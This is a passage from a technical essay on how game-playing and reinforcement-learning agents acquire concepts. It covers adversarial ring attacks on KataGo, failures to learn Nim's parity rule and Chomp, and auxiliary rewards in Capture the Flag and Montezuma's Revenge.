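The network's architecture is a likely reason. As in AlphaZero's chess network, the filters combine only neighbouring points, so a stone in one corner can affect the calculation in the opposite corner only after 18 layers. AlphaGo Zero's network had 20 residual blocks, enough to span the board, so distance alone didn't prevent it from reading ladders. But the network also has to read every step of a ladder correctly. At 95% accuracy per step, it would read a 20-step ladder correctly only 36% of the time. Partial knowledge of ladders therefore improves its predictions very little, whereas it can learn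 life and death from small groups first.

A search can read a ladder with little computation, since the line hardly branches, but only if the network gives the right moves high probability. According to the overview of known weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), many Go programs misread ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo avoids the problem because its developer, David Wu, wrote a separate ladder-reading routine and gave the network its results as an input, so KataGo's skill with ladders is poor evidence of what a program can learn from reward. Wu also added global pooling, which gives the network's layers a summary of the whole board. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he explains that convolution alone has too limited a reach.

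### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In one sample of games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program.

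The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves until move 189.

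This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo without search. Against the regular version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million. Yet amateurs beat it easily, and in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about the level of a novice. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing well.

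People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, an independent version of KataGo, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations a move. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs, so it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a flaw in one particular network.

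More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations a move, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five. In Hex, the search could find the saving move before the network had learned the pattern, and that move then became a training target. In these Go positions, the search relies on the network's mistaken estimates and can recommend the wrong move, so the final result of the game is often the only training signal that contradicts those estimates.

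### Breaking the ring with one stone

Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical positions to find out what KataGo was responding to. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change did not affect the best next moves, the safety of any group or any of the liberty counts, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. A hand-built pair of positions gave the same result.

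The researchers then looked inside the network and found that, at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the entire board when the ring was broken. Those channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the swapped stone made no difference to it. The same channels changed most when KataGo later trained on ring positions. This links them to the mistake, but the researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would improve.

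Wu has suggested that the network may judge a group's safety by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. This could give a good count in a group without a loop, but in a ring the information can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with 8 liberties could then look as safe as a group with 16, which would explain why KataGo is so confident about rings that are about to die. The idea remains a hypothesis, and it has to account for the liberty counts, computed by hand-written code, that KataGo's inputs already include for some cases.

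### Retraining on encircled groups

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He chose many of these positions by hand so that similar rings appeared with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning only 5.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

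In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this contest with later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more intensive defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The table shows how often the best ring attack on each network won.

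| KataGo network | Training on rings | Attack's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attack's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 35% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

The figures from 2023 to 2024 show that more than a year of retraining had not removed KataGo's weakness. Training the attack on the May 2024 network took only 9% as much computing as training the network itself. The rise in the figures doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because each row involves a different attack with a different amount of training.

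Defending against a known attack was much easier. After Wu added positions from two newer adversaries in early 2024, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 simulations, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 simulations. The second adversary had not used a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position prevented it from recapturing, even though the network's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids.

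The nine-round version usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary with less than 5% as much training still won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence did make some attacks harder. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the defended version lost 66% of ordinary games to the network it started from.

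These tests cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024. The project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this type, so their results don't show how well the 2025 and 2026 versions resist attack.

### Rare positions, architecture or a substitute concept

Convolutional networks were an obvious possible cause, since every program known to have the weakness probably used one. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant parts of the board in a single layer. They trained it from scratch on its own games until it reached roughly top human level at 32,768 simulations a move. An adversary trained against it still used a ring to win 78% of games, even when the transformer ran 65,536 simulations a move. The original adversary, which had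 never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer ran 512 simulations a move, which is surprising for such a weak player.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the mistake, though a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of convolution and transformer that other researchers found more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. The adversaries are also evidence that convolutional networks can learn something useful about rings. Their own convolutional networks have only 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the first KataGo network they beat, but they still learned to build rings and capture them. They sometimes miss a chance to capture a ring, so their own understanding may be incomplete.

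Rarity better explains why the mistake survived self-play. Rings seldom arise in normal games, and the same network plays both sides. If it rates a ring as safe when playing the owner's side, it probably does the same when playing the opponent's and so doesn't attack. The mistake then doesn't affect the result, so training doesn't correct it. Ladders are harder to calculate, but they come up in ordinary play, and misreading one can lose stones within the same game. This may be why AlphaGo Zero eventually learned them.

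Retraining against known attacks supports this explanation, because a small share of ring positions produced a large improvement. But if rarity were the whole problem, training on many rings should have taught KataGo to handle new ones. Rings appeared in a large part of the nine-round version's training, and it still lost to variants that a person would see as the same trick. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned does not carry over smoothly between variants.

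Both findings fit the idea that KataGo learned a substitute concept, a way of judging safety that works for the groups in its own games but fails when a group closes into a loop. The most direct evidence is the one-stone experiment, which changes the loop and almost nothing else. Retraining appears to have added corrections for particular kinds of ring without replacing the underlying method. A substitute would explain why the failure is so consistent, and it could have survived training because such loops are rare.

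It is still unclear whether self-play or deep learning in general causes the narrow corrections. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that use a varied population of opponents or directly seek strategies that no opponent can exploit. If a network trained that way from the start still failed on new rings, self-play would be a less likely cause.

The reward correctly penalized KataGo for losing the ring, because KataGo then lost the game and the score recorded the loss. In the video game CoinRun, by contrast, the reward fit two different goals. At least some rings were also learnable, whereas the winning rule in the counting game Nim can be too hard for a similar network to learn. KataGo's concept of a safe group became as accurate as its games against itself required. Those games gave it dense feedback about Go as a whole but almost none about rings, so the average feedback over all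 of training is weak evidence of whether any particular concept will be complete.

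## Nim and Chomp: win-or-lose feedback with an unlearned rule

KataGo's mistake about rings could persist because rings hardly ever arose in its games against itself. In Nim, a much simpler game, one property decides every position, so every move in self-play involves that property. As in chess, the feedback is a win or a loss at the end of each game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained programs on Nim with AlphaZero's method and found that the network judged the property less accurately as the board grew, doing about as well as guessing with only seven heaps of counters.

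### The nim-sum

A Nim board consists of heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players can make the same moves from any position. Chess is not impartial, because White can't move Black's pieces.

Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. To find out who is winning, write each heap's size in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The nim-sum has a 1 in every odd column and a 0 in every even one. This is how it works out for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

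| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. In symbols, $1 \oplus 3 \oplus 5 \oplus 7 \oplus 9 = 9$, where $\oplus$ stands for this addition without carrying.

The player to move can force a win exactly when the nim-sum is nonzero. A move changes exactly one heap, so it always turns a nim-sum of zero into a nonzero one. From any nonzero nim-sum $s$, the player can shrink at least one heap from size $x$ to $x \oplus s$, which makes the nim-sum zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who restores zero on every turn eventually takes the last counter.

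In the example, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which reduces it to $9 \oplus 9 = 0$. No other move wins, because each of the other heaps would have to grow (the heap of 7, for instance, to $7 \oplus 9 = 14$).

Each column of the nim-sum is a parity. For example, on a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, the winning move leaves one counter in the larger heap if the number of single counters is odd, and none if it is even. A player who always gets this right has computed the parity of the single counters.

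### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis used boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads its input one item at a time and updates a memory after each. The input was a row with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one removed, and a marker between heaps. An LSTM could in principle compute a parity by flipping one stored bit whenever it reads a 1. A single layer with 128 units fed both the policy and value outputs, and adding more layers made training unstable.

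| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value output correct | Policy output | Rating in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% | Well above random | Rises quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% | Closer to random | Rises more slowly |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | Nearly the same as random | Levels off after about 420 rounds |

The ratings come from games against earlier versions of the same program. Even with seven heaps, they kept rising for much of the training while the network still couldn't tell winning positions from losing ones. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. On a board with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one, a program can become a champion by memorising an opening move, but it has to compute parity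 to become an expert.

The accuracy figures need a higher baseline than 50%, because most Nim positions are winning for the player to move. On the five-heap board, 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero. A program that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time, so the network's 90% is weak evidence that it learned the rule. With seven heaps, that program would be right about 94% of the time. The seven-heap network did much worse than that, unless Zhou and Riis balanced their 10,000 test positions between wins and losses.

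In self-play, the loser's positions, about half of each game, get a target of −1, which explains why the network didn't settle on always predicting a win. If 94% of the positions in a game are winning for the player to move but only half get a +1, at least 44% of the targets contradict perfect play. This is a rough estimate, because early self-play doesn't visit all positions equally often. But Zhou and Riis cite their earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels was enough to keep models from predicting parity better than chance on moderately long inputs.

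### Winning moves missed after 4 million simulations

The policy output gave the winning move a probability of 97.9% on the starting position with five heaps, which the program had seen in every game. Zhou and Riis then tested [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy output gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight.

The value output correctly rated the board after that move as lost, at −0.99, but the search didn't find the winning move. The move received one visit in a search of 65,536 simulations and about nine, or 0.00021%, in the full search of 4,194,304. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a simple program that stored the result of each one could have solved it with a tiny fraction of the computation.

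More search did help in one of the six-heap positions, [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10]. The four moves with the highest policy probabilities all lose there, but the top one had only 47.4%, which left the search more room to try alternatives. The winning move got 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after 4 million.

With seven heaps, the network failed on the starting position. It gave similar probabilities to all 49 moves and values near zero to the resulting positions. Three of the moves win. Zhou and Riis list one of them incorrectly, as taking seven counters from the heap of nine; by the nim-sum, the winning move takes three. After 4 million simulations, the other two had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% each would get from an even split.

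In chess, search usually makes up for this weakness. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on an artificial position in which the pawn moves on one side of the board work like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy output gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value output rated the winning move correctly, and the search switched to that move after a few simulations. The line was short, and the rest of Leela's chess knowledge still applied. On a large Nim board, neither output helps the search correct the other.

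### The same training loop with a lookup table

The self-play feedback, rather than the network, could have caused these failures. In early games, a player who reaches a nim-sum of zero often loses the advantage on the next turn, so the right move may barely improve the chance of winning. Zhou and Riis therefore ran the same training loop on five heaps with two lookup tables in place of the network, one storing each position's move probabilities and the other its value. After each search, the program moved the stored numbers part of the way toward the new targets.

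Both tables became about 80% accurate. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the network's policy output, which suggests that self-play supplied usable targets on this board and that the network had trouble learning a rule from them. The value table was no more accurate than the network's value output, but neither value result means much, since always predicting a win would be 90% accurate.

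A lookup table has no concepts because it learns about each position separately. This works on five heaps, where the program visits the same few thousand positions repeatedly. A large board has too many positions for that, so a player needs a rule that carries over to new ones. The experiment shows that the feedback was enough for memorising a small game, but it doesn't show that the feedback would be enough on seven heaps.

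In the other control, Zhou and Riis kept the network and changed the game. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. A player with no counters left to take loses, so the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. In a test position with eight counters for each side, it gave one player's three single-counter moves a total probability of 93%, and the other player's two single-counter moves a total of 83%.

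This rules out some kinds of programming error and shows that the network could read the board. It is weaker evidence that parity was the obstacle, because the new game is also easier in every other way. Taking one is the right move in every position, so the network didn't have to compare positions. A stricter control would use a game whose best move depends on the whole board but not on parity.

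### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

Covering part of the board shows how parity differs from the concepts in chess. If a quarter of a chessboard is covered, an extra queen on the visible part still makes a win more likely, so a network that has learned only part of what matters can already make better forecasts. On the five-heap Nim board, suppose the largest heap is covered and each of its ten possible sizes, from 0 to 9, is equally likely. The visible heaps have a nim-sum between 0 and 7, and the position is a loss only if the covered heap's size equals that nim-sum. The chance of a loss is therefore 10%, whatever the visible heaps contain.

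Zhou and Riis argue more generally that once part of an impartial game is hidden, the rest may have no correlation with the result. This isn't true of every part of their boards. If only the smallest heap is hidden and the others have a nim-sum above 1, the position is certainly a win. Small regularities like this may be part of what the networks learned on smaller boards, but they don't together make up the rule.

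Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a theorem based on a similar idea. In their problem, each input is a random string of $d$ bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of the positions is odd or even. The network has to learn to predict the label from examples.

Let $F_h(\mathbf{w})$ be the average error of a network with parameters $\mathbf{w}$ when the correct rule is $h$. Training follows the gradient $\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w})$, so this gradient needs to depend on $h$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure how much it changes when $h$ is drawn at random from a set of possible rules $\mathcal{H}$, and they prove an upper limit:

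$$\mathbb{E}_h\left\|\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(\mathbf{w})\right\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible rules, and $G(\mathbf{w})^2$ is a bound on the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The theorem requires that no two rules are correlated. Parities meet this condition because the parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings. There are $2^d$ subsets, so the limit is $G(\mathbf{w})^2/2^d$. With 30 bits, that is less than a billionth of $G(\mathbf{w})^2$.

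The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it doesn't bring the network closer to the right one. This holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks. In the researchers' experiment, a network with one hidden layer was large enough to represent all of these parities, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

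The theorem makes the Nim results less surprising, but it doesn't prove they had to happen. It covers a parity chosen at random from a huge set, while the rule of Nim is always the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the problem is not hard when the subset is known and fixed in advance, and that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of a whole string. The theorem's inputs are also uniformly random, unlike the positions in self-play games. The distinction between how often feedback comes and what a gradient can extract from it does carry over to Nim. A seven-heap game between random players lasts about 16 moves and can't end in a draw, so wins and losses come more often than in chess, and far more often than rewards in video games where an agent may never score.

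### Small networks and missing steps

Zhou and Riis did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim, and a later attempt could improve on their experiments in several ways. Their network was tiny, and their search ran at most 100 simulations a move, compared with the 800 that AlphaZero used in training. The network also had to learn that the order of the heaps doesn't matter, which other architectures build in. They did not test those architectures or newer versions of the search. A larger project could quite possibly get past seven heaps, though the theoretical results suggest that each further heap would still make the problem harder.

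Changing the training signal can matter more than changing the size of the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures at a time, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network had to output a parity that depended on all the slopes. They trained one version only on the parity and another on both the parity and the correct slope for each picture. The first version learned much more slowly, even with eight times as many training steps, and it made no visible progress when each input had enough pictures. They traced the difference to the gradients, which were noisier and less informative when the parity was the only target.

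Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, found a way to make Nim easier without adding labels for the steps, by showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. The current position already determines the best move, but seeing the previous one too allows a player to keep a winning position without computing the nim-sum of the whole board.

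Suppose a player has just taken the heap of nine and left [1, 3, 5, 7], with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent reduces the 5 to 3. This changes the nim-sum by $5 \oplus 3 = 6$, which the player can compute from that heap alone. The player now needs to make the same change again, and can do so by reducing the 7 to $7 \oplus 6 = 1$. This leaves [1, 3, 3, 1], with a nim-sum of zero.

Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with a million examples of correct replies. The network that saw only the current position stayed near chance, while the one that saw both positions became nearly perfect. However, both networks learned from labelled examples rather than self-play, and Riis says he has no guarantee that self-play would discover such a solution. The rule also works only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved. It preserves a winning position but doesn't find one, so a network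 could learn it without having a concept of the nim-sum.

He also proves a limit on networks that see a single position. If a network has a fixed depth and its weights come from a fixed, limited set of values, a simple type of circuit called $\mathrm{AC}^0$ can do the same computation. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, and mathematicians have long known that they can't compute parity for inputs of every length without becoming impractically large. Therefore no network of this kind can play perfectly on Nim boards of every size, however well it is trained. The proof doesn't apply to networks that take more steps on larger boards, as the LSTM in the earlier experiments does, so it can't explain why that network failed on seven heaps.

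### Chomp and Connect Four with a solver's help

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried both remedies inside AlphaZero's self-play loop, adding earlier positions to the input and providing extra labels. They used a convolutional network with nine residual blocks and ran 800 simulations a move, so their experiments also address some of the doubts about the Nim study's small scale. But their training runs were short, with 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four.

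Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. Like Nim, Chomp is an impartial game, so every position has a Grundy number, the size of the single Nim heap it is equivalent to. It is the smallest non-negative whole number that isn't the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is zero. A computer can calculate these numbers for small boards, but nobody knows a simple formula for Chomp in general, like the nim-sum for Nim.

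Square boards are an exception. The first player can take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. Whenever the opponent then takes squares from one, the first player takes the same number from the other, as in Nim with two equal heaps. In the games that Kong and colleagues recorded on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero with standard training found this opening and copied every move correctly.

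Adding one column breaks the symmetry, and the results were very different. On the 9×10 board, only two of the 90 first moves win, and on the 10×11 board, only one of 110 does. After standard training, the program got the first move wrong in all 60 test games on each board. It usually played well only near the end, when few squares were left.

Kong and colleagues then trained a version that saw the three most recent positions. They trained another with an additional term in its loss:

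$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log p(a \mid s)$$

The first two terms are AlphaZero's usual ones. In the last, $p$ is the network's policy and $q$ is an exact solver's target, which puts nearly all the probability on the best moves in position $s$. The constant $\lambda$ sets this term's weight. The search and the game results stayed as they were, so the solver influenced the program only through what the network learned.

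| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Three positions as input | 0 of 60 | 48% | 18% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Solver's labels | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Three positions as input | 0 of 60 | 46% | 29% |
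| Chomp 10×11 | Solver's labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | Solver's labels | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |

Seeing earlier positions did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues explain that a Nim move changes one heap, so two successive positions reveal exactly how the nim-sum has changed. A Chomp move removes a block of squares and can affect the Grundy number in ways that depend on the rest of the board. Riis's method therefore depends on a special feature of Nim, and it has yet to be shown to work even in Nim with self-play.

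The solver's labels made a large difference even though the network and the search budget were unchanged, so the network already had the capacity to play the 10×11 game perfectly and had only lacked a good enough training target. The gradient bound concerns a different difficulty, in which no architecture helps because the gradient carries almost no information. In Chomp, labeling the best move in each position provided a usable signal for gradient descent.

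It is less clear that the network learned the rule behind the labels. The 10×11 version made no mistakes in full games but missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the network may be fragile in positions that perfect play never reaches. It was a champion but not an expert, in Zhou and Riis's terms. The random samples are small, and nobody probed the network for Grundy numbers, so it might have represented them in some positions or only learned which moves to make in the games it saw.

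Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, gives a reason not to blame parity for every missed move. It isn't an impartial game, but standard training still led to mistakes in every game, with the first coming within the first two moves on average. The test was stricter than in Chomp, because the solver counts a slow win as a mistake when a faster one exists. The labels delayed the first mistake to about the sixth move but did not eliminate mistakes.

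Wrong results in the self-play data may be part of the problem in both games. In test games by the standard Connect Four program, players won from 14% of the positions that were lost against perfect play. The corresponding figures in Chomp were 3% and 4%. Such positions would give the value output the wrong target in training. The counts leave out the opposite error, where the player to move loses from a winning position. With the solver's labels, the share in Connect Four was slightly higher, at 17%, so the labels improved the choice of moves without making the game results more reliable. Kong and colleagues conclude that weak training targets are a plausible cause of the failures, but that they would need to vary the search budget and architecture to isolate it.

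## Capture the Flag and Montezuma's Revenge: learning when reward is rare

The programs failed to learn the rule for Nim or Chomp even though every game ends in a win or a loss. In Capture the Flag and Montezuma's Revenge, learning is difficult from the start because a beginner rarely earns any reward that distinguishes one attempt from another. Researchers got agents to learn both games by adding training signals that are not part of the stated goal, so those signals partly explain whatever concepts the agents acquired.

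### One result for 4,500 actions

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. A player who is tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play this inside the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, 2019). The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and played two against two, on maps that changed from game to game. The researchers' 2018 preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describes the training in detail.

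An agent acts 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a game. The researchers trained one version against copies of itself, with the result of each game as its only reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A chart in *Capture the Flag* (2019), DeepMind's own summary of the work, shows that this version's rating stayed close to a random player's throughout 450,000 training games.

Self-play probably helped less than in chess, because two teams of beginners rarely capture anything and most of their games would end 0–0, with the same reward for everyone. Even a win would be weak evidence about most of the actions that led to it. The agents discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per action, so a reward 30 seconds (450 actions) away counted for about 1% of its value ($0.99^{450} \approx 0.011$). Unlike AlphaZero, they had no search to provide a target for each action.

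### Internal rewards that evolved

Quake registers 13 kinds of event during a game, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent who carries it. The successful agents, which the researchers named FTW (For the Win), received an internal reward for each event. If $\rho_t$ is the event at time $t$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is a table of weights, training has two levels:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}) = \Pr(\text{the team of } \pi^{\mathbf{w}} \text{ wins})$$

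Reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$ to increase the discounted sum of internal rewards. An evolutionary process changes the reward weights $\mathbf{w}$ so that the resulting policy, $\pi^{\mathbf{w}}$, wins more often. The researchers trained 30 agents together and periodically compared them in pairs. If one agent was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, reward weights and training settings, then randomly raised or lowered a few of those weights and settings, usually by 20%.

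The researchers had chosen the events and decided which were good and which were bad. Each weight started with the sign they gave it and a random size, and a 20% change can't reverse a sign. Evolution could therefore adjust how much a tag was worth, but the researchers had already specified that capturing flags is good. Early in training, the weight on picking up the enemy flag was large. It later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for enemy captures doubled.

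Two comparisons suggest that frequent rewards made learning possible and that evolving their weights made the agents better. A self-play agent learned the game when Quake's standard points (such as 6 for a capture and 1 for picking up the flag) replaced the win-only reward, though it stayed below strong human players. The researchers also trained one population with those fixed points and another, otherwise identical, with evolved weights. In a variant without opponents, where two copies of an agent fetch flags together, the first population scored 14 flags a match and the second 23. This variant tests only navigation and teamwork.

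The full FTW agent, which also had a memory that worked at two speeds, scored 37. It overtook strong human players after about 180,000 games. Fast reflexes explain part of its success, but strong human players still won only 21% of the time against agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained with a delay of about a quarter of a second.

### Who holds the flag

To find out what the agents represented, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 in the future, which gave 200 features. They then used 4.5 million game situations to fit a linear probe for each feature, which predicted it from the numbers that the agent's network carries from one step to the next.

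Accuracy here is the probability that a probe scores a random situation with the feature higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The FTW agent's probe reached 91% for detecting that both flags are lying away from their bases, against 70% for the self-play agent trained on Quake's points. We can't tell from this gap how much the evolved rewards contributed, because the two agents also differed in their memory and their training partners.

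The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammate's situation. The evolved weights on the internal rewards also shifted from flags toward tagging, as one would expect if those rewards determined the order. But agents start every game at their own base, so they may have learned about it first simply because they saw it most.

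Single neurons came to represent some facts. One neuron was active exactly when the agent's teammate held the flag. This fact could be read from the network's overall activity after about 45,000 games, but no single neuron represented it until around 200,000.

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training." This is right in the sense that nobody labelled flags or bases for the agents. But the definitions of all 13 events refer to the flag, so an agent can't predict its internal reward well without making distinctions about flags. The game also displays each flag's status on the screen, which makes the current status easier to learn than the past or future status. And the researchers ran no interventions to test whether the agents use the information that the probes detect.

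### Auxiliary tasks

All of these agents, including the win-only one, had a further source of feedback. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, had introduced extra objectives that train the same network as the main task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

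The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}}$ trains the value output further on stored experience. For pixel control, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}^{(c)}$, the program divides the screen into a grid and trains a separate policy for each cell $c$ to change the pixels there as much as possible. The agent never follows these policies when it plays. Their only purpose is to make the shared layers represent how actions affect the world. For reward prediction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$, the network predicts from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from moments just before a nonzero reward, so the network trains on rare rewards far more often than they occur.

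Agents with these objectives averaged 87% of an expert human's score on a set of 3D tasks that includes mazes with apples to collect, compared with 54% for agents without them. They also learned about ten times faster. The objectives need no expert knowledge, unlike the solver's labels that improved play in Chomp and Connect Four.

Pixel control can train a network before the agent has earned any reward, but reward prediction cannot until the agent has earned some. The Capture the Flag agent that was rewarded only for winning trained on both objectives and still played like a random player. The auxiliary tasks may have taught it about its surroundings, but they did not train it to pick up flags.

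### The long way to the first key

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, a single player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still uses it as its example of sparse reward. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key.

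Random play almost never gets that far. Random moves tend to cancel each other out, so the player seldom travels the length of a ladder, and can lose a life with one bad jump. Partial progress earns nothing, even if the player reaches the last ladder. DQN, an early deep learning agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

### How zero reward erases distinctions

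A plain policy gradient leaves the network unchanged when there is no reward, but DQN and its successors learn differently, and for them a lack of reward can do damage. Their networks estimate $Q(x, a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $x$, by training toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $x'$ is the next situation. If $r$ is always zero, the only consistent estimate is zero for every action everywhere. Training therefore pushes the network to treat all situations alike.

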